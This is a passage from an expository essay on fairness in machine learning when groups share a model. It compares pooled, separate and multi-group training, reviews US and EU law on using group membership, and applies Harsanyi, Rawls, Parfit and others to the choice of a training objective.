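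In linear regression, estimation error grows roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients. With 100 coefficients and the same disagreement, the minority would need about 1,800 examples instead of 18. No such simple count exists for a large neural network, so a developer has to compare the shared and separate models on new cases.

### Experiments on pooling

In *To Pool or Not To Pool*, Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024) simulated three groups that supplied 75%, 20% and 5% of the data. Each group had its own logistic regression rule with 15 inputs, and the smallest group's rule was closer to the majority's than the middle group's was. Averaged over seven runs, pooled training almost always gave the two smaller groups lower risk than separate training. Separate training gave the smallest group lower risk only at the largest sample size, when that group had about 1,638 examples.

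The break-even rule predicts an earlier switch for the middle group than for the smallest, because the middle group had more data and disagreed more with the majority. Cousins and colleagues report a switch only for the smallest group, so the rule is at best a rough guide to their results.

Cousins and colleagues' theory explains why pooling helps when data are scarce. Pooled training is unlikely to select a model that fits the other groups badly, so those groups' data reduce the range of models it could plausibly select. This makes training less able to fit chance patterns in the small group's data. In one example, they measured how well the available models could fit random noise. For a group with 500 of 10,000 examples, narrowing the range of models lowered this measure from 0.183 to 0.135. For the largest group, with 6,500 examples, it barely changed.

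Dwork and colleagues tested linear regression on more than 40 public data sets, using an arbitrary yes-or-no feature to define two groups of at least 100 examples each. On several of them, fully separate models did significantly worse than one model with the group as an input. Separate models did better when each could also learn from the other group's examples at a reduced weight. Because the groups were arbitrary, these results can't show how often real demographic groups would benefit from separate models.

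### Designs between one model and several

A developer can compromise between pooling and separation by giving the other group's examples less weight. At the break-even point in the table, the shared dial and the separate dial both leave the minority with an excess of 0.225. Setting the minority's dial with each majority answer counted as about a tenth of a minority answer reduces the excess to 0.124. The best weight depends on how much the groups disagree, which the developer doesn't know. Dwork and colleagues choose it by testing different weights on data left out of training, but a small group has little data to spare for this.

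Telling the model which group each person belongs to works only if the model is flexible enough to use that information. Dwork and colleagues saw a hint of this when they trained a linear classifier to find people in suits. Of the 506 suit pictures in their set, 462 showed men. The classifier's top ten women included one in a tuxedo, and adding gender as an input didn't change the list. A separate classifier for women replaced two of the ten pictures. They present this only as an anecdote, and the two approaches were equally accurate overall.

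A developer can also share most of a model between groups and give each group its own version of the rest, such as the last layer of a neural network. Suppose 95 of the 100 regression coefficients are the same for both groups and the developer knows which ones. The developer then has to estimate only five coefficients from the minority's examples alone, and the break-even point falls from about 1,800 examples to about 90. But if the shared part doesn't suit the minority, more minority data won't fix it. The shared-traits reward models probably have the same weakness.

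Personalisation extends the division to individual users. Almost no user supplies enough examples to train a whole model, so personalised systems usually share one model and learn a short code for each user, as the more successful reward models in the previous experiments did.

### Whether each group would choose its own model

Ustun and colleagues propose two conditions for separate models. Each group should have no higher risk under its own model than under the pooled model (*rationality*) or any other group's model (*envy-freeness*). If both hold and people want accurate predictions, a group has no reason to hide or misreport its membership. Both conditions concern averages, so some members of a group may still get worse predictions from its model.

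If each group is given the model with the lowest error rate on its training data, both conditions hold on that data but may fail on new cases. Ustun and colleagues derive a sample size that guarantees both conditions with high probability, but it is very large. With four groups, a class of a million models and a margin of 10 percentage points in the training data, it is about 91,000 examples per group for 95% confidence.

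Their practical method starts with the pooled model and splits the population step by step, for example by sex and then by age. At each step it chooses the split least likely to violate the conditions. It then tests each arrangement on held-out data and discards those that significantly harm a group. The table compares the method with training a separate logistic regression for every group. Gains and gaps are in percentage points of accuracy. A violation is a statistically significant failure of either condition on new cases.

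| Prediction task | Groups | Models chosen | Largest gain for a group | Change in largest gap between groups | Violations | Violations with one logistic regression per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 12 | 9 | 10.0 | +1.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Sleep apnoea | 6 | 2 | 30.8 | −6.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rearrest | 6 | 2 | 2.2 | −2.6 | 0 | 3 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | +0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 6 | 6 | 14.4 | −8.4 | 0 | 0 |

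In two of the five tasks, the gap between groups widened without significant harm to any group. A developer who looked only at the gap would reject those arrangements, even though going back to the pooled model might help nobody.

The zeros are weaker evidence for small groups than for large ones. The method assumes that a group prefers its own model unless the data show otherwise. With 12 groups and nine models, it makes 108 comparisons and applies a strict correction for that number. A group with 50 held-out cases could be 20 percentage points worse off under its own model without the method rejecting the arrangement. Ustun and colleagues mention a stricter version that would require evidence for separation. It would protect small groups better but leave more of them with the pooled model.

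### One predictor for many overlapping groups

Separate models are harder to use when groups overlap. An older woman with a regional accent belongs to at least three groups, and the best model for older people may be a bad one for her accent. Many combinations of attributes have too few examples to train a separate model.

*Multi-group learning*, which Rothblum and Yona introduced, looks for a single predictor f such that, for every group g on a list,

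R_g(f) ≤ the lowest R_g(h) for any model h in the class + a small error.

Every group then has low regret. Since a class may contain no such model, f is usually a combination of models from the class.

Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, prove that such a predictor needs little more data than training for one group chosen in advance. Up to a constant, their error term is

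√(ln(number of models × number of groups) / n_g),

where n_g is the number of examples from group g. With a million models, covering 1,000 groups instead of one raises this error by only 22%. Halving the error takes four times as much data, compared with about 256 times under the guarantee for Rothblum and Yona's original algorithm.

Tosh and Hsu's method treats each pair of a model and a group as an expert that predicts only for members of its group. It goes through the training examples one at a time and adjusts the weights of the experts whose groups include that example, according to their losses. For a new person, it picks a model at random, using the weights that the experts for that person's groups had during training. They also offer a simpler predictor, a list of rules such as "if the speaker is over 70, use this model", but its guarantee is weaker and depends on the size of the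 smallest group.

*Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* gives a simple method with the better guarantee for groups nested inside each other, such as women and women over 65. The method uses a subgroup's own model only if that model beats the larger group's by a clear margin. On 12 US census data sets, it was at least as accurate as both pooled and separate training. It improved simple models more than complex ones, as one would expect if complex models already adapt to the groups.

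Such guarantees are still of little use to very small groups. With a million models and 100 groups, the margin in the theorem exceeds the maximum possible loss for any group with fewer than about 13,600 examples. A developer who followed the theorem exactly would never give such a group its own model.

Under favourable conditions, error can fall much faster with more data. Earlier proofs of this required every group to have a perfect model in the class, a case that *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) also concentrates on. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) replaces that requirement with a weaker one. In yes-or-no classification, it is enough that the class contains the ideal classifier for the group and that the probability of a yes is never close to one half. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion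 to 1/n_g instead of 1/√n_g, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 10 times as much data instead of 100 times.

The developer doesn't need to know which groups meet the condition, because one predictor achieves the faster rate for those that do and the slower rate for the rest. Sun and colleagues also prove that the condition can't be weakened in some natural ways. For example, it isn't enough for a group's best model to be clearly better than its rivals on average over the group. It may also have to be better within each part of the group whose members belong to the same other groups.

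The faster rate mainly helps groups that have many examples but make up a small share of the data. Suppose there are a million training examples, a million models and 100 groups, and the right answer always has a probability of at least 60%. Even with the unspecified constants in both bounds set to their lowest allowed value, the new bound is lower than the old one only for groups with more than about 22,000 examples. Actual errors may be well below either bound.

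### Unknown and mistaken membership

Using separate models or a multi-group predictor requires knowing a person's groups at the time of prediction. But many people have mixed backgrounds, don't fit the developer's categories or would rather not disclose their groups. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that treating group membership as an input oversimplifies it, and that it isn't clear how finely to divide the population. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) presents a method that aims to learn a useful division without sensitive attributes and to train separate models that leave no group worse off.

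A developer can also guess membership from other data, but wrong guesses can harm the majority. Suppose a building's thermostats use guesses that are wrong for 5% of each group. If they act on every guess and the minority's share is 1%, the minority's excess falls from 0.98Δ² to 0.05Δ². The majority's excess rises from 0.0001Δ² to 0.05Δ², and the average loss rises with it, because 84% of the people who get the minority's temperature belong to the majority. A model trained to minimise average loss would give the guess little weight, leaving the minority with an excess of about 0.72Δ².

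### The law on using group membership

Using a separate model for each group can count as unequal treatment even if it helps everyone. Dwork and colleagues warn that some jurisdictions forbid using different methods for different groups, or weighting the same attributes differently, in tasks such as hiring.

In the United States, whether separate models are legal depends mainly on the type of decision. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate hiring models for men and women would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Credit law is usually read as forbidding separate lending models by race or sex too. These laws concern decisions about jobs and loans, so they are much less likely to stop a company from offering different speech models for different accents.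 Ustun and colleagues think using sex or ethnicity can be acceptable in medicine, provided that it benefits each group.

The European Union changed its rules on sensitive data in 2026. Its AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, process certain sensitive data to detect and correct bias. These *special categories* of data include ethnic origin, political opinions and health, but not sex or age. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, according to a document on the Austrian Parliament's website. The EU's data protection authorities responded in January 2026 that such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports. The provisional agreement restored that standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Digital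 Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* dates the agreement to 7 May 2026.

The EU published the final law, Regulation 2026/1744, on 24 July (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026), and it entered into force three days later (IAPP, *Rewriting the rules of AI*). It adds Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets a provider of a high-risk system process special categories of data to correct bias only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The provider must also restrict reuse, keep the data secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias. DLA Piper stresses that a provider must meet all of these safeguards. The article also extends the permission beyond high-risk systems.

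The same law postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For those systems, sensitive data may be used to look for bias before the law requires anyone to look for it. A separate proposal to amend the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, was still going through the legislative process on 1 July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

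Article 4a covers detecting and correcting bias, which is different from using a person's group to make each prediction. A developer could use ethnic origin to measure a speech recogniser's errors, collect more recordings from the badly served groups, retrain the shared model and then delete the data on ethnicity. If the recogniser instead used each user's ethnic origin to select a model, the developer would have to keep processing that information and would probably need another legal basis, such as explicit consent. Letting users choose a speech model by accent might bring most of the same benefit without recording anyone's ethnic origin.

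## Is minimising the average fair?

When groups share a model, someone must decide how much each group's loss counts. ERM weights each group's average loss by its share of the training examples. Philosophers and economists have long argued about similar choices, such as how to distribute income and medical treatment and whom to rescue. But their arguments are about how well people's lives go, whereas a developer minimises a measure of error, such as the fraction of words the model gets wrong.

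### An equal chance of being anyone

The best-known argument for the average comes from an economist, John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, separates personal preferences from moral judgements. Someone who favours capitalism because he is a wealthy capitalist has only a personal preference. To judge morally, he would have to choose as if he could end up in anyone's place. The argument runs as follows:

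1. A moral judgement about how to arrange a society of n people is the choice someone would make with a chance of 1/n of taking each person's place.
2. A rational person facing a risk chooses the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much each outcome matters to the person who lives with it.
3. With equal chances, expected utility is the average of everyone's utility.
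4. The morally better arrangement is therefore the one with the higher average utility.

Applying this to a shared model also requires assuming that loss measures lost utility on the same scale for everyone. A chooser with a chance α of belonging to the minority then expects a loss of α · R_min + (1 − α) · R_maj, which is the aggregate risk. In the thermostat problem with a minority of 10%, the chooser sets the dial to 20.4 degrees, accepting a 10% chance of an excess of 0.81Δ² in return for a 90% chance of an excess of 0.01Δ².

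Even with that premise, the argument doesn't quite justify ERM. Harsanyi's lottery is over people, while ERM averages over training examples and so gives too little weight to a group that is under-represented in the data. The lottery also has to include people who gave up on the service. Otherwise the average could improve because badly served users left.

### Whether loss measures welfare

Error rates are a poor measure of harm. A rise in error rate from 0.05 to 0.10 adds as much to the average as a rise from 0.40 to 0.45, but may do a quite different amount of harm. A few wrong words are easy to correct, but a transcript with many errors can take longer to correct than to type from scratch. Harm can also level off, because if a transcript with 60% of its words wrong is already useless, one with 80% wrong is hardly worse.

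Suppose harm grows with the square of the loss, and set Δ to 1. At 20.4 degrees, which minimises average loss, Harsanyi's chooser expects a harm of 0.1 × 0.81² + 0.9 × 0.01², or about 0.066. The expected harm is 0.0625 at 22 degrees and reaches its minimum of 0.031 at 21.3 degrees. The equal-chance argument then counts against minimising average loss, even without giving the minority special priority.

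The same loss can also matter more to one person than to another. Someone who can't type may depend on a speech recogniser that others use only for convenience. Harsanyi thinks people can compare such harms in principle, because he believes the same psychological laws shape everyone's preferences, so anyone with another person's biology and history would want what that person wants. He concedes that real comparisons are often wrong, but points out that people make them whenever they decide which friend needs their help more.

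ERM does not account for how much a unit of loss hurts each person. If each unit hurt a minority member nine times as much as a majority member, a minority of 10% would deserve the same total weight as the majority, and the setting that maximises average welfare would be 22 degrees. Pooled votes on chatbot answers also omit how much each person has at stake, as in the Pell Grant example.

The philosopher John Rawls raised a different objection. The utilities in Harsanyi's argument come from people's choices between gambles, and Rawls held that a taste for gambling is morally irrelevant. Harsanyi replied that such choices reveal how much people care about the outcomes. Someone who pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000 must need the large sum badly and hardly miss the small one. This is a reasonable defence of utility but not of loss, because the definition of word error rate isn't based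 on people's choices between risks.

The risks also accumulate, because a person with a minority accent is recognised less accurately in every sentence, and perhaps by every company's recogniser. The chooser would have to consider the total, and if harm grows faster than loss, repeated losses for the same people do more harm than the same losses spread across many people.

### The position of the worst-off

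In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also imagines people choosing without knowing their place in society, but he gives them no probabilities of ending up in each position. He argues that they would judge each arrangement by the worst position it could leave them in, a rule called *maximin*. The result is the *difference principle*, which evaluates social arrangements by how well the least advantaged people do.

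Hashimoto and colleagues apply this to machine learning by treating accuracy as "a resource to be allocated", so that minimising the worst-group risk corresponds to maximising the welfare of the worst-off group. They also borrow Rawls's claim that the difference principle is stable because minorities will consent to it and try to maintain it. In their own model, stability depends on whether users stay. Harsanyi doubted that a sense of justice could hold a society together for long, but his doubt doesn't affect this model, because its users need only prefer software that works.

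Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the disagreement is about moral ideals, not a technical error in decision theory. Rawls's version models autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's models impersonality. On this view, although a developer usually has some estimate of each group's share, that does not settle the matter in favour of Harsanyi's rule, because knowing α does not establish that α ought to affect how people are treated.

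Leaving out probabilities doesn't automatically lead to maximin either. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists maximin as one of four rules for choosing without them. Another is the principle of indifference, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. This rule weights groups by size if the possibilities are people, but weights them equally if the possibilities are groups, in which case the thermostat goes to 22 degrees. A third rule, minimax regret, amounts to minimising the worst group's regret when the chooser doesn't know which group they belong to.

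Harsanyi argues against maximin with examples. Someone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one in New York because the flight might crash, however small the chance. In a moral example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. It would also put a very slight improvement for one severely disabled person ahead of higher education for any number of gifted students.

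Shared models can create the same problem. In Agarwal and Zhang's example, minimising the worst-group risk helped the noisy group slightly but harmed the predictable group much more.

Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", and that he did not intend it for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that a country faces the same choice when it allocates medical staff among hundreds of thousands of patients. His answer is good if macro and micro differ only in the number of people affected, but weaker if Rawls's principle concerns a kind of institution, such as a constitution or a tax system, that shapes people's whole lives.

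In Harsanyi's moral examples, the better-off person also has more to gain. The examples are strong evidence against giving the worst-off absolute priority, but they do not show that the average is the right standard when a great many people each gain a little and a few lose heavily.

### Error rates and the goods Rawls meant

Rawls measured advantage by *primary goods*, which include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Error rates are not primary goods, but they can affect them. A false face match can deprive someone of their liberty, and a speech recogniser that misunderstands candidates in job interviews can cost them income.

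Hashimoto and colleagues' method borrows the form of Rawls's reasoning but applies it to a different good, the model's accuracy, so the worst-served group need not be the least advantaged in Rawls's sense. Suppose a wealthy community speaks with a rare accent. Minimising the worst-group risk could improve that community's transcripts while worsening those of poorer people with a common accent. This would satisfy the method's objective, but the difference principle gives no reason to do it.

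The comparison is closest for systems that people can't avoid and that affect their basic rights, such as police face recognition. It is weakest for a dictation app with several competitors.

Harsanyi acknowledges that maximin has the practical advantage of depending less on detailed comparisons between people. A developer who uses it has to know which group is worst off under each model and how that group's position compares across models. To compute average welfare, the developer also has to know the size of every group's gains and losses on a common scale.

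### Giving larger losses more weight

A less extreme view gives the worse-off extra weight but not absolute priority. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, calls this the Priority View: benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. The extra weight does not depend on how they compare with others. In the same way, people at high altitude would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down.

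Utilitarians also often favour helping the badly off, because the same resources usually do them more good. On the Priority View, a benefit of the same size matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Parfit describes this as utility having diminishing moral importance, just as resources have diminishing marginal utility.

One way to turn this into a training objective is the *power mean*, which Cousins and colleagues use to combine group risks:

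M_p = (α · R_min^p + (1 − α) · R_maj^p)^(1/p), with p at least 1.

At p = 1 this is the aggregate risk, and as p grows without limit it approaches the worst-group risk. Cousins and colleagues cite work that derives this family from general principles. One is that raising a group's risk should never improve the overall score. Another is that it is better to shift harm from worse-off groups to better-off ones.

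In the thermostat problem, let t be the dial's distance from the majority's value as a fraction of Δ. With the groups' excesses as their risks, minimising M_p has the same effect as using a loss of |error|^(2p), and the earlier formula for such losses gives

(1 − t)/t = ((1 − α)/α)^(1/(2p − 1)).

The table shows the results for a minority of 10%, with excesses in units of Δ².

| p | Dial | Minority's excess | Majority's excess | Aggregate excess |
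|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 21.0 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 21.3 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 21.8 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 21.9 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 22.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Moving from p = 1 to p = 2 gives the minority 63% of the improvement it would get from minimax training, while raising the aggregate loss by only 32% as much as minimax training would.

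At any fixed p, the minority's excess loss still depends on its size. With p = 2, it is 0.46 when the minority's share is 10%, 0.68 at 1% and 0.83 at 0.1%. Under minimax training, it is 0.25 at all three shares.

The Priority View doesn't determine p. Parfit says that people must use their judgement to decide how much benefit to the better-off would outweigh a benefit to the worse-off. The result also depends on what counts as zero loss. If both groups have unavoidable noise of Δ² and the developer counts it, the setting at p = 2 moves from 21.3 back to about 20.6, because the groups' total losses are proportionally closer. Leaving out the noise gives the minority more help, but ignores part of how badly off people are.

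The Priority View also concerns individuals, while this objective uses group averages. The objective therefore gives no extra weight to a majority member with terrible transcripts, but it gives a minority member with perfect ones the same weight as everyone else in their group.

Harsanyi's chooser also reached a setting of 21.3 degrees when harm grew with the square of the loss. A developer might therefore choose p = 2 either because she thinks large losses do disproportionate harm or because she thinks harm to badly off people matters more. If she accepts both reasons, she should apply both adjustments, which would mean a higher p.

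### Sharing in proportion

Proportional fairness considers people's benefits instead of their losses, measuring each benefit from a reference point such as having no software at all. An arrangement is *proportionally fair* if no alternative would make the percentage changes in people's benefits add up to more than zero. If the developer can mix options, this is the arrangement with the highest average logarithm of benefit, so doubling a small benefit counts as much as doubling a large one.

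Suppose the reference point in the thermostat problem is a loss of Δ², which each group would have if the dial were set to the other's temperature. For a minority of 10%, the proportionally fair setting is then about 20.9 degrees, with an excess of 0.61Δ² for the minority and 0.05Δ² for the majority. If the reference point is a loss of 4Δ² instead, the setting falls to 20.5 degrees. The worse the reference point, the closer the result is to minimising the average, so this approach also depends on a choice that can't be made from the data.

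The appeal of proportional fairness is clearest when a compromise is impossible but groups can take turns. Suppose 90% of people always want one answer and 10% always want another. Minimising the average error never gives the minority's answer, minimax training gives it half the time, and proportional fairness gives it 10% of the time.

More generally, if the developer can choose among models at random, proportional fairness guarantees a group with share α at least a fraction α of the largest benefit it could have had. ERM gives no such guarantee and can leave a group with nothing. For a group of 1%, though, the guarantee is only 1% of that benefit. Choosing at random is also unsuitable for some tasks. It may be a good way to vary the examples a chatbot uses, but a patient given the wrong dose of a drug doesn't benefit when other patients get the right one.

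### Whether numbers should count

All the rules discussed so far, except maximin, minimax regret and equal weights for groups, count a larger group's interests for more. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that numbers should matter in themselves. He imagines having a drug that could save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth. Most people would save the five because they think five deaths are worse than one. Taurek then supposes instead that the drug belongs to David, and asks how anyone could persuade him to give it up. If told that five deaths would be worse, David can ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, and no one person would suffer the loss of all five lives.

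Taurek suggests tossing a coin. This is a poor rule for the thermostat, because a coin toss between 20 and 24 degrees gives each group an expected excess of 0.5Δ², twice what each would have at 22. The rule is more relevant when no compromise exists, but it then implies that a developer has no more reason to avoid a serious error for a million people than the same error for one.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) rejects Taurek's claim that suffering does not add up. He argues that a person can sensibly judge that having fifty minor headaches would be worse than having one migraine. If fifty people each have one such headache, there is about as much suffering as if one person had all fifty, even though no one feels all of it.

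Many people still think that no number of small harms could justify a terrible harm to one person. Parfit suggests that they may really want to help whoever would end up worst off. He tests this by asking whether we should save one person with arthritis from blindness, or many blind people from arthritis. Blindness is the greater harm, but the single person would not end up worse off than the others, because without help each of them would have both conditions. Anyone who would help the blind people doesn't always put the largest single harm first. For a developer, a group's error rate on one system may therefore matter less than its members' overall situation.

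In "Contractualism and utilitarianism", an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon takes a position between Taurek and the utilitarians. He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each objection to a rule has to come from one person's point of view, so many small complaints don't add up to a large one.

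In a later book, Scanlon imagines a technician trapped by equipment in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon holds that the rescue should not wait, however many viewers there are. When the harms are of equal size, he still lets the choice depend on how many people would suffer them, so he would save five people from death instead of one.

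On a simple reading, a person's complaint about a shared model is how much better another model would have served them. Giving priority to the largest complaint is then close to minimising the worst regret. This rule gives Harsanyi's antibiotic to the otherwise healthy patient, who has more to lose, and it protects a small group from a large loss that would slightly reduce everyone else's. But it has the same weakness as minimising the worst regret, because the largest complaint may depend on an alternative that hardly anyone would want.

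Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, argues that people need not choose between always saving the greater number and always tossing a coin. They might give little weight to small differences in group size but still take very large ones into account, which is roughly how the power mean behaves at a high p.

### Equal risk and levelling down

Many fairness methods aim to equalise risks, which is a different goal from helping the worst-off. Parfit distinguishes two reasons for wanting equality. *Telic* egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. *Deontic* egalitarians object to inequality only when it involves a wrong, such as an unfair division of goods.

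The main argument against the telic view, which holds that inequality is bad in itself, is the *levelling-down objection*. If the view is right, removing inequality is an improvement in one respect, even when it only makes the better-off worse off. Blinding everyone who can see would then be in one way better than leaving some people sighted and others blind. Likewise, making a speech recogniser worse for the majority would close the gap without helping any minority speakers.

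*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness methods reduce gaps between groups by making some or all groups worse off. Developers can do this without intending to. For example, a hospital could equalise cancer detection rates by missing more cancers among the patients it used to serve well. The paper proposes setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead.

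Egalitarians reply that equality is only one of several values. Parfit quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who accepts that universal blindness would be better in one respect but would not blind anybody. The thermostat makes this reply precise. Suppose the developer minimises

aggregate risk + λ · (R_min − R_maj),

where λ is the weight on the gap and the minority is worse off. The majority's risk then has a total weight of 1 − α − λ. As long as λ is below 1 − α, raising the majority's risk without helping the minority always makes the objective worse. The best setting is t = α + λ, up to the midpoint. With a minority of 10%, a λ of 0.4 already brings the dial to 22 degrees and equalises the risks, well below the value of 0.9 at which pure levelling down would start to look attractive.

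Parfit (2012) considers this kind of reply insufficient. A theory can rank outcomes correctly overall and still be wrong about which facts make them better. If a pointless loss is not good in any way, the telic view is mistaken in implying that it is, even when other values outweigh that supposed good. This is a serious objection to the theory, but it matters less to a developer choosing an objective, because only the overall ranking affects which model people get.

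Deontic egalitarians avoid the objection because they need not think levelling down improves anything. Their view also explains why an accuracy gap within one company's product can be more troubling than an equal gap between products in two countries with no contact. The company decides how to divide accuracy among its users, and it may owe them a reason for treating them unequally.

Levelling down can sometimes help the worse-off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell allow that it may be justified when it breaks up an entrenched advantage. Suppose an employer uses a speech recogniser to rank job candidates. Errors in minority speakers' transcripts lower their rank, and better transcripts for the majority lower it further. Making the majority's transcripts equally bad would give minority speakers a fairer chance of a job, although their own error rate would not change. The measured loss does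 not reflect this benefit because it leaves out the competition for jobs. In private dictation, speakers do not compete, so nobody gains from another person's bad transcripts.

### Three hard cases

The two-candidate example from the discussion of limits weighs tiny benefits for many people against grave harms to a few. Model B lowers the majority's risk from 0.02 to 0.01 but raises the 1% minority's risk from 0 to 0.98.

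Another hard case is **a minority that is costly to serve**. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two projects. The first would lower the error rate of a 1% minority from 0.40 to 0.35, and the second would lower the majority's from 0.10 to 0.09. The table shows which project each rule selects. For proportional fairness, benefit is the fraction of correct words.

| Rule | Tiny savings or grave harm | Costly minority |
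|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | Model B | Majority's project |
| Power mean, p = 2 | Model A | Majority's project |
| Proportional fairness | Model A | Majority's project |
| Lowest worst-group risk | Model A | Minority's project |
| Lowest worst regret | Model A | Minority's project |
| Smallest gap | Model A | Minority's project |

Minimising the average is the only rule that selects model B, and it does so by a narrow margin. A power mean with p = 1.01, which gives slightly more weight to larger losses, selects model A. But giving larger losses moderately more weight doesn't protect every minority. With p = 2, the power mean selects model B once the minority is smaller than about one person in 3,200, compared with one in 99 under the average. People who think that a loss of 0.98 to one person can't be justified by savings of 0.01 each to any number of others have to reject adding up gains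 and losses across people altogether, as Scanlon does.

The case of the costly minority is harder to judge. Its project would help each member five times as much as the other project would help each majority member, but there are 99 times as many people in the majority. Under the power mean, the majority's project still ranks first at p = 3, but the minority's ranks first by p = 4. The judgement depends largely on why the minority is costly to serve. Recording a thousand hours of speech costs roughly the same for a group of ten thousand people as for a group of a million, so the cost per person can be high simply because the group is small. Minimising the average counts that higher cost fully against the group. Someone who compares individual complaints would say that a person's claim is no weaker when few others share it.

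Giving absolute priority to the worst-off also has a problem, because a group that is very hard to serve could use up the whole budget for ever smaller improvements. A developer who compared individual gains would turn to the majority once the next project for the minority would help each minority member less than another project would help each majority member.

When a group supplies few recordings because the product has never worked for it, its small contribution is a weak reason for the model to serve it less well. A developer might still argue that people who contribute little data deserve less from the model, and Parfit describes views on which only those who help to produce a good are entitled to a share.

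None of the rules in the table directly accounts for past injustice. Two minorities with the same losses get the same treatment, even if one has few medical records because hospitals used to turn its members away and the other has few because it arrived recently. Parfit sets such histories aside to study distribution on its own, but notes the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection that justice depends on how a distribution came about.

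The Priority View can take some account of the past, since Parfit argues that people who have already suffered more have a stronger claim to be spared future pain. If each minority member in the thermostat problem already carries a disadvantage equivalent to a loss of 0.5Δ², counting it with p = 2 moves the dial from 21.3 to about 21.6 degrees and lowers the minority's excess from 0.46Δ² to 0.37Δ². But the adjustment would be the same whether the disadvantage came from wrongdoing or bad luck, so this rule compensates only for hardship. Deontic egalitarians can give the wrong itself some weight, though they still have to explain why developers should repair a wrong they did not commit.

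A developer's responsibility is clearer when the training data record unjust decisions. Suppose employers used to reject qualified members of a minority, and a company trains a model to predict what those employers would have decided. A perfect model would have zero loss for both groups, and therefore the lowest possible average loss, the lowest worst-group risk and no gap between the groups, but it would still reject qualified people. Changing the weights on the groups' losses can't correct this, so the developer has to change what the model is trained to predict.
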